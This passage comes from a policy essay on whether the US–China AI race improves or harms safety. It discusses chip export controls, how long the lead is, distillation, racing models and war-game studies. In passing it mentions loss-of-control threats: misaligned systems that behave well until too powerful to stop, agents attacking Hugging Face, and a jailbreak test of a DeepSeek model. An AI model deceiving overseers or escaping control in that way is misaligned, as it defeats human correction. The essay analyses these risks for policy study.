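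Two other studies find similar language in official records. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what companies wrote when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would decide a global competition. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups passages from the congressional AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 by theme. One theme is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. The head of one AI company, for instance, urged senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation.

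This method can establish who promoted the idea, when, and how they might profit. It can't establish that officials would have been calm about China otherwise. The Transformer article itself accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also describes how Biden's officials used the race to justify restricting exports, and Trump's used it to justify a sharp reversal in policy. Officials seem able to fit the race to whatever policy they prefer, which makes it hard to say who is leading whom. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supported two of the think tanks that it says influenced Biden's officials.)

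Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats.

Evidence that the rivalry is real had grown by September 2026. Three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, possibly with their government's knowledge. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that automatically finds security flaws, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, sounded much like Bessent when he said that China would "never allow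 any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

The agencies are a party to the rivalry, and Gao isn't an official. Copying a competitor's model also doesn't show that a company wants superintelligence, since it may only want to sell something similar for less. But Z.AI does say it wants AI that improves itself, so the claim that only Americans are racing looks weaker than it did a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues had written that even if China was not racing, it might feel compelled to once the story of a race took hold. The story could then have been exaggerated when companies began telling it and be fairly accurate now, much as OpenAI's founders helped bring about the competition they expected.

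### How the same evidence could move officials in opposite directions

Officials who deny the danger might change course after seeing evidence of it, while those who think it manageable might take the same evidence as a reason to hurry.

The small model of two rival states shows the difference, with the same payoffs as before (2 for a controlled win, −5 for a rival's, −10 for loss of control). Suppose an official puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent for either side, so building alone is worth +1.88 to her. Then an incident like the attack on Hugging Face convinces her that the chance is 20 per cent for either side. Building alone is now worth −0.4, and she would hold back if she trusted the rival to do the same. If the rival were certain to build, she would still race, but she would gain less by doing so.

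Her colleague already worries about AI. He puts his own side's chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the rival's at 30 per cent. He concludes from the same incident that careless developers are even worse than he thought, so he raises the rival's figure to 50 per cent and leaves his own side's unchanged. Building alone is still worth +0.8 to him, and the advantage of finishing first rather than second has grown from 7.3 to 8.3.

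His reading is easiest to hold when the failure happens somewhere else. An accident at a Chinese company might convince officials in Washington that they had to win, but an accident at the American company with the best reputation for safety should make him doubt his own 10 per cent. It therefore matters whether campaigners who publicise a failure blame one developer or the methods that all developers use.

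Evidence that Chinese engineers could not control superintelligence should make Bessent less afraid of China winning the race, though it would give him a new worry about an accident there.

Evidence of danger may also change officials' views very little. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed their break-ins before Trump spoke about things that wouldn't happen, and he blamed the people raising the alarm. Similarly, Mythos alarmed Beijing mainly because a rival had that capability, and Beijing wanted it too. If Qian is right that Americans worry more because they have seen more, Chinese engineers may become more worried as their models catch up. They might then want to slow down, or, like Tang, to spend billions on safety and keep going.

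## Whether a lead over rivals can be turned into time for safety

Officials who want America to win the AI race rarely say what it should do about dangerous AI after winning. The build-first argument depends on the answer, because its fifth premise is that finishing first lets a careful developer protect everyone else. If that developer finishes an aligned system in March and a careless rival finishes a misaligned one in October, somebody has to use those seven months to prepare for the rival's system or to stop it.

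### What coming first could achieve

The most modest hope is that aligned AI could help with defence by finding security flaws, so that a rogue system that appeared later would have fewer to exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

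But a fix helps only once people install it, and some attacks are harder to defend against than hacking. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worries more about biological attacks, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He also argues that only "comparably powerful AI" could defend a country against an enemy's AI-run drones and hacking. A careful developer therefore has to keep building and aligning stronger systems as its rivals improve.

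Another hope is that the leader would set the rules. Anthropic expects the countries that build the most capable AI to shape how everyone else uses it, especially if the rest of the world runs on their chips and models. But other countries would have to want the leader's technology enough to accept its conditions, so the rules would protect people least from a developer that doesn't need that technology. Rules can also come too late to control models that have already been released. Chinese companies often release the weights of their models (the numerical settings that training produced) for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

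The most ambitious hope is that the leader would become strong enough to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Amodei imagines democracies so far ahead in AI that they could contain autocracies. They would need something close to a decisive military advantage to force a nuclear-armed state to shut down a data centre. Amodei suspects AI could provide one, perhaps by finding nuclear submarines or attacking the satellites that warn of a launch. He raises this as a reason to fear an autocracy's AI and admits it may not be feasible, but the same reasoning would apply to a democracy's AI.

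Such an advantage would also have to last. Amodei thinks it might, because each generation of AI helps to design the next and the leader could keep pulling away. Yet his November essay proposes speed limits on this kind of self-improvement. A country that relies on self-improvement to stay ahead gives its own researchers the least time to check each new system. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

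### Getting a lead in order to spend it

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. A developer with a one-year lead could in principle stop building for eleven months, work on alignment, and still be first. People who work on AI safety sometimes call this "burning the lead".

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave a margin for getting safety right. Amodei's proposal that year for a coalition of democracies also relied on a lead, but more to put pressure on other countries than to gain time. He later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He also wanted protection against dangerous AI, so he needed a way to get it without letting China jump ahead.

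In his January 2026 essay, he proposed that democracies deny autocracies chips and the machines for making them, which would slow the autocracies down for a few years. This would give democracies a "buffer" that they could use to build AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He expected it to let them slow down only slightly.

By September Amodei wanted a more definite slowdown, but he kept the same limit. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because slowing more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He thought that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

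Anthropic has some evidence for the charge that Chinese companies are careless. Its *2028* paper says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common trick for getting round safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The difference is large, but it concerns people misusing a model rather than a model acting against its makers. "Carefully preventing" was a generous description of American companies' record on the latter, since the essay that used the phrase was prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face.

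### Chip controls and the *2028* paper

Training AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and companies in America and allied countries make the best ones. America introduced its first sweeping export controls on this technology in October 2022, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the policy. Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to keep strong controls in a Wall Street Journal article he co-wrote. Later that year Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

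The *2028* paper, published in May 2026, makes the most detailed case. It cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that if America tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have kept up partly through loopholes. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover selling a chip but not renting time on it from abroad. Anthropic wants Washington to close both routes, tighten controls on chipmaking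 equipment, punish companies that copy American models, and promote American AI abroad. It believes these measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with "at least several months" now.

Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so outside opinions are useful. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says America's lead in computing power is almost certainly its largest single advantage. It quotes a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the "most severe problem".

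It is less clear that Anthropic's plan leads to more careful development. The paper argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip precautions, and that America could talk to China about safety more productively from far ahead. But in its favourable scenario for 2028, America is 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is still growing, and there is no slowdown to work on alignment. Anthropic also says that "race" is a misleading word because the contest has no finish line. If so, a country can't wait until it has won to slow down, and has to choose when to give up part of its lead while it is still competing.

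In September Amodei again asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing called his proposal a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state-run China Daily said the plan was meant to widen the gap and give American companies breathing room. That is a roughly accurate description of Amodei's buffer.

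### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. This only approximates the gap between America and China, because some open models are American and Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but it based this estimate only on cyber tasks.

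A newer and broader estimate, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China six or seven months behind overall. It relies mainly on Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from the day a model is released, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The article therefore suggests adding about two months. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April that China's best models were behind by "several months or more".

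In September Amodei wanted "even an extra year or two" for alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The table compares that extra time with leads of different lengths, on the assumption that American companies reach each new level of capability one or two years later than they otherwise would and China doesn't slow down.

| Lead before slowing | Left after one year | Left after two years |
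|---|---|---|
| 7 months (models already released) | −5 months | −17 months |
| 9 months (allowing for unreleased models) | −3 months | −15 months |
| 13 months (if China could not copy) | 1 month | −11 months |
| 24 months (the most Anthropic aims for) | 12 months | 0 |

A negative number means China would be ahead. On present estimates the lead is less than a year, so the rest of the time Amodei wants would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks measures on chips and security could widen the lead over three to five years. But he also fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet much sooner, within six to twelve months.

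The table also overstates how useful a lead is. Under the build-first argument, a careful developer needs time to align its system and then time to use it to protect people before a careless rival catches up. If protecting people meant spending six months repairing the world's most important software, a seven-month lead would leave one month for extra work on alignment.

All these figures concern the quality of AI models, which is only part of what makes a country strong. Bauschard points out that America might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. To field drones, a country with a better model still has to find the minerals, make the parts and train the soldiers.

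### Copying and theft

Chinese companies can shorten a lead by learning from the companies in front. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on many answers collected from a stronger one. American companies forbid competitors to do this, so some Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in September.

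According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to measure how much distillation shortens the American lead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving it close to the one Epoch measured. The agreement is encouraging, though evidence about distillation is scarce.

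According to ChinaTalk, the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a company a few months behind can also copy research ideas and buy the same training data later for much less money. It compares this to cycling, where riding behind someone takes less effort.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to make the models harder to copy through distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it still expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps least with programming, the skill most useful for building the next generation of AI, because customers can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and a copier can check the code by running it.

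Stealing a model's weights would erase the lead even faster, because the thief would have the model itself. Even if the stolen model were well aligned, the thief could retrain it to do something else. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights. He says the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state's spies and would probably need help. He would use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve their security and so protect the remaining lead.

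### Slowing down may cost less than it seems

A follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing. Chinese companies would get new material to copy six months later, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would give American companies time to check a model before selling it, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside their laboratories, which is the slowdown Amodei wants.

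According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power would shorten America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving some up shortens the lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, and every doubling adds the same amount of time, then halving America's computing power would shorten its lead by a little over three months.

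Parrack thinks America should regard computing power as its main advantage and worry less about its few months' lead in research. He estimates that America has about 9 times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. If both companies had equally capable AI, he estimates, the American one would do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could instead match its competitor's speed with 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. America could then use up its few months' lead and still avoid falling behind. This depends on the chip controls holding, and on China not pooling its computing power in one project while American companies compete separately.

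He also suggests that slowing down could make progress faster overall, because accidents cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates how much safety laws would reduce America's lead. He considers laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, and proposals to make those companies test for dangerous abilities. He estimates that the tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent. He allows another 1 per cent for the next set of laws. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

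Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one or two years, so on his figures the safety laws would delay America by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about twofold and the lead to between four and seven months. Anyone who opposes safety laws for fear of losing to China should therefore object much more strongly to selling it chips. Alexander is persuasive about these laws, but publishing policies and running tests would delay America far less than spending a year on alignment.

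### Do the next few years decide everything?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a short lead matters much. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he complains that people have been predicting AGI within two years for as long as he has worked in the field. Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. A one-year slip doesn't refute the forecast, but Ding is right that the plan to turn a lead into time for safety depends on that forecast. If AI takes ten years to change the balance of power, today's seven-month lead will no longer matter, and chip controls would have given China a decade of added incentive to build its own chip industry.

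He also questions Anthropic's claim that armies could put new AI capabilities into use in "weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten earlier technologies, and their adoption took much longer. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

A reader replied that Ding was too dismissive of the possibility that AI will improve itself very quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra expects transformative capabilities within about three years, though he says people should discount such forecasts "in a healthy way".

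Slow adoption is more reassuring about China's army than about loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need the economy to reorganise around them, but defence is slow because thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies must each install repairs and change how they work. If Ding is right about how slowly organisations adopt new technology, a careful developer would need a longer lead to protect them.

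Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer, and he warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming lead could provoke an attack by making Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

Even a long lead gives time for safety only if someone decides to use it that way, and some people would never think the lead was long enough. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who believes that would think each extra month of alignment work brings the greatest risk a month closer, however large America's lead is.

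Amodei has a better answer than most, because he can point to delays and lost revenue at Anthropic. But these delays reduce Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic stops for three months and the others carry on, America's lead over China hardly changes, and none of it has been used to improve safety at the other companies. Amodei would handle competition between American companies through common standards and laws, so the US government would have to help decide when to use the national lead for safety.

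The officials who might make that decision have mostly talked about staying ahead. Amodei's rule that America can slow down by as much as its lead sets only an upper limit, so they would still have to decide how much of the lead to use. A government that was serious about using its lead for safety could say in advance how many months ahead is enough, and which safety work it would require once America had that lead.

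## Whether racing makes alignment harder to achieve

A country that wants a lead to gain time for safety work may have to rush to get it. Premise 6 of the build-first argument is that racing adds at least as much safety as it takes away.

Most of the evidence on whether racing makes alignment harder comes from mathematical models and from people playing games, because nobody can run the same race both fast and slowly and compare the results. A little comes from what AI developers have done so far.

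### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

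A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1 point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.8 of a point. But it also loses 1 point of safety in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.5 of a point. Both teams therefore cut their precautions until the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to total safety.

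With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
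| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams to the race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

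More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they all know every team's capability, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. At e = 1, a team that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because taking more care would tempt the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

Secrecy doesn't necessarily make a race safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because its teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other later.

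### Why solvable alignment may not be enough

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up one unit of score. Alignment is therefore solvable in this model, and every team knows how to solve it, but a race between two teams can still have a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

How much the teams cut corners on safety depends on µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Someone who thinks alignment takes little effort would choose a high µ. At µ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, because cutting corners gains them too little. But if alignment seems possible but likely to take a lot of time and resources, a low µ fits better, and as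 µ approaches zero the teams take no precautions.

The belief that alignment is easy therefore supports premise 6, but the belief that it is merely achievable doesn't. The build-first argument requires alignment to be hard enough that a careless rival would fail, but to take little enough time and effort that a careful developer in a hurry would still do it. Both can be true, but the harder alignment is, the more likely the first condition is to hold and the less likely the second.

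The model's numbers aren't real-world measurements. It also leaves out some important possibilities, such as a team staying out of the race or a losing team's AI causing harm. It shows how a race could lead teams to skip precautions that all of them could have taken, but not how much a real race would reduce safety.

### How much extra risk would justify entering?

The earlier model of two rival states treated the winner's risk of losing control as fixed. Suppose instead that haste raises it. The payoffs are still 2 for winning with control, −5 if the rival wins with control and −10 if the winner loses control. The rival is certain to build, and its risk of losing control would be 30 per cent if it raced alone. If the other state enters the race, each is equally likely to finish first, but the winner's risk rises to r.

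Staying out is worth

−(0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 10) = −6.5

Entering is worth

½[2(1 − r) − 10r] + ½[−5(1 − r) − 10r] = −1.5 − 8.5r

Entering is better than staying out if −1.5 − 8.5r is greater than −6.5, which is true when the risk, r, is below 5/8.5, or about 59 per cent. If haste raises the risk to 50 per cent, entering is worth −5.75 and the state should race. If haste raises it to 70 per cent, entering is worth −7.45 and the state should stay out, even though its rival will build regardless.

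A state could therefore nearly double the chance of catastrophe and still be acting in its own interest, because it wants to avoid defeat enough to accept the extra 29 points of risk. Someone who cared only about loss of control would stay out of the race once r rose above 30 per cent. If loss of control scored −100 instead of −10, the state's threshold would be about 32 per cent, so it would accept only about 2 extra points of risk.

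Under the build-first argument, one side may be more careful than the other. Suppose that, if neither hurried, the careful state would have a 30 per cent risk of losing control of its AI and its rival a 50 per cent risk. If each is equally likely to win, the careful state's entry lowers the overall risk from 50 to 40 per cent. But if racing adds more than 10 percentage points to each side's risk, its entry makes loss of control more likely.

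The state might join the race anyway. With the same payoffs, it benefits from entering as long as haste adds less than about 35 points. Between 10 and 35 points, its leaders have a good selfish reason to race, but can't honestly say they are racing to make the world safer.

The calculation assumes that a rival with no competitor would slow down to the calmer pace. If the rival is already racing someone else, staying out does less good.

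### What a decisive advantage would imply

The power argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden jump in capability. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a jump, perhaps caused by AI improving AI, would also make control harder, because methods that worked before the jump might fail after it and there would be very little time to find new ones. If the assumption is true, loss of control is therefore more likely as well as more harmful.

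Racing also gives rivals a reason to attack. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its deterrent might strike data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. It might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not know about the project, but something that needs so much electricity and so many chips is unlikely to stay secret. Or it might expect to win, but only if the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

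Finally, the few people in control of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States, because the people running it would find a coup much easier, and the secrecy of a race would make it harder for courts and legislatures to restrain them.

Much of this applies equally to the rival's project. If superintelligence arrives in a sudden jump, Chinese engineers will have as little time as American ones. If the rival is certain to build superintelligence, a danger that is the same whoever builds it gives a state no reason to stay out of the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore make a stronger case for both sides stopping together than for one side stopping alone. Their argument matters for premise 6 mainly because it holds that a race pushes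 states to move resources out of control research and to choose quicker, more dangerous designs.

Tyranny at home and war both affect the choice to enter the race. If the race brought a 20 per cent chance of a war as bad as defeat, in addition to its other harms, the 59 per cent threshold would fall to 47 per cent. Without that risk of war, the threshold would be 53 per cent if victory were worth nothing because the winner's citizens lost their freedom. If victory were as bad as defeat, the threshold would be 30 per cent, and no amount of haste would be worthwhile.

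### Two other cases against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant most of what people who favour racing believe, but they rely less on any single danger. Besides takeover by a misaligned AI, they list four other possible catastrophes, none of which requires alignment to fail. Someone in control of aligned AI could use it to rule the world. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could pile up until institutions collapsed, or people could gradually hand over so much to obedient AI systems that they no longer ran their own societies. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Some of the risks could also arise long after the first AGI, when the winner of the race might think the danger was over.

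Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, are more doubtful about preventive war, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack might not stop the programme. They also find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips.

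The two papers differ from *The Manhattan Trap* partly in what they expect governments to know. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed states, because an uninformed one would have no reason to race. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to go to war over it but more likely to underestimate a rogue AI. Since such leaders are also more likely to build it badly, one can't simply add the danger of war to the danger of carelessness.

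Rendall and colleagues say a race would make alignment harder by leaving less time to work on it and diverting money and people from it. They say America and China would also find it harder to cooperate on safety research, and companies and governments would keep more secrets, so the public would have less chance to object. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much each would matter.

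### Forty-three simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which players act out a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among different AI technologies. It can keep its actions or its research split secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a final roll usually decides whether it is safe. If several teams finish together, each rolls, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome.

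In the games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew of the danger, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. Those playing companies told governments how important safety was but often neglected it until the last moment. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to build AI jointly, but usually at least one party broke the agreement. Games often went better when the players paused before anyone reached AGI.

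Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that the losing side in a race would resort to force. They are weak evidence. The three people who ran the games had also designed them, decided how the players' actions turned out, and helped write the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43, and they give few exact counts. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and so that AI would advance faster than they themselves expected. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so the games say little about how Chinese leaders would behave. (The players who took those parts were at least as diligent about AI safety as the ones playing Americans.)

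There were also no games without a race for comparison. And going ahead in the last turn puts nobody in danger and gives the player a chance to find out how the story ends. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on real models over safety concerns, which suggests that real developers can be more cautious than the players were, although neither company thought it was one step from winning everything.

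*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a more controlled study, a laboratory game in which players' choices depended partly on their position in the race. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but they also added to the player's own risk. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and the rest of the game was the same. However, participants risked only their own reward, whereas a real developer would also be risking everyone else's future.

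### Do stronger models make alignment easier?

Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need frontier models can also be used to defend speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning. If alignment advances mainly because AI advances, slowing AI down also slows alignment, and racing reduces safety less than its critics think.

This is a good reason to build the next model, but a poor reason to rush on to the one after it. If researchers need six months to learn what they can from each generation of AI, a new generation every year leaves them six months to spare. If a race brings one every three months, they are only halfway through when the next arrives. Better automated researchers might shorten the six months, but a race would probably shorten the gap between generations too.

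A company also has to give alignment researchers enough computing power. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Fortune reported OpenAI had broken the promise, and that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. One would expect this if competition drew resources away from safety, but it is only one case, and OpenAI might have neglected the team even without competitors.

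Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors when opposing AI regulation. This suggests that the idea of a race can weaken outside checks even if engineers don't skip any tests.

### Can competition reward care?

A developer might gain customers by being careful, since a company won't keep using an agent that deletes its files. One commenter in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that teams may have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to be useful in the real world.

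*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a formal version of this idea. A safe developer competes with an unsafe one that works s times as fast (s is speed here, not safety). They share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, unless somebody finds out that the unsafe developer has cut corners, in which case the safe one gets the whole market. If the chance of discovery is p, the safe developer can expect

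pb + (1 − p)b/(s + 1)

minus the cost of its precautions. If the unsafe developer is three times as fast and nobody ever finds out, the safe one gets a quarter of the market. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the safe one can expect 62.5 per cent of it. Care wins more than half the market whenever p is above one third.

Competition for customers who can leave an unsafe product could make ordinary products much safer, and outside inspectors could raise the chance that problems are found. But someone has to discover the problem while customers can still switch. If a misaligned system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, the chance of discovering the problem in time is close to zero, and this is the failure that matters most.

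### What if the careful developers stay out?

Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn that people willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. A careful developer could take this as the best reason to enter the race, since staying out would make a reckless developer more likely to win.

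But a reckless developer is also the hardest kind to beat while taking precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one unit compared with taking none. At µ = 1, a team that takes every precaution can't beat one that takes none, however capable it is. At µ = 4, it wins about 28 per cent of the time if both teams draw their capabilities from the same distribution. To do better, it must either start with a large advantage in capability or drop some of the precautions that were its reason for entering.

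Leading American companies do have a large advantage in computing power, and few of those 72 programmes can have been serious competitors at the frontier. The careful companies could probably stay ahead of most reckless ones without rushing. Their closest rivals are one another, and the build-first argument gives them the least reason to race against each other.

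## Whether racers would stop if they came to think AI uncontrollable

A developer that stopped believing anyone could align advanced AI would lose its safety reason for racing. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says that people can build AI safely and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken literally, this means Anthropic would stop regardless of what its competitors did. That goes further than its position in June, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms.

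### What would change Anthropic's mind?

Amodei doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz objects that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

It would be hard for a developer to find out that AI is uncontrollable. Believing that AI can be built safely means believing that some method would work. An accident shows only that one method failed, so the developer can always hope that the next one will succeed. It would be easier to hold Anthropic to a promise stated as a probability. If Anthropic said it would stop once it thought its next model had a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, evidence could raise its estimate to that level long before anyone proved alignment impossible.

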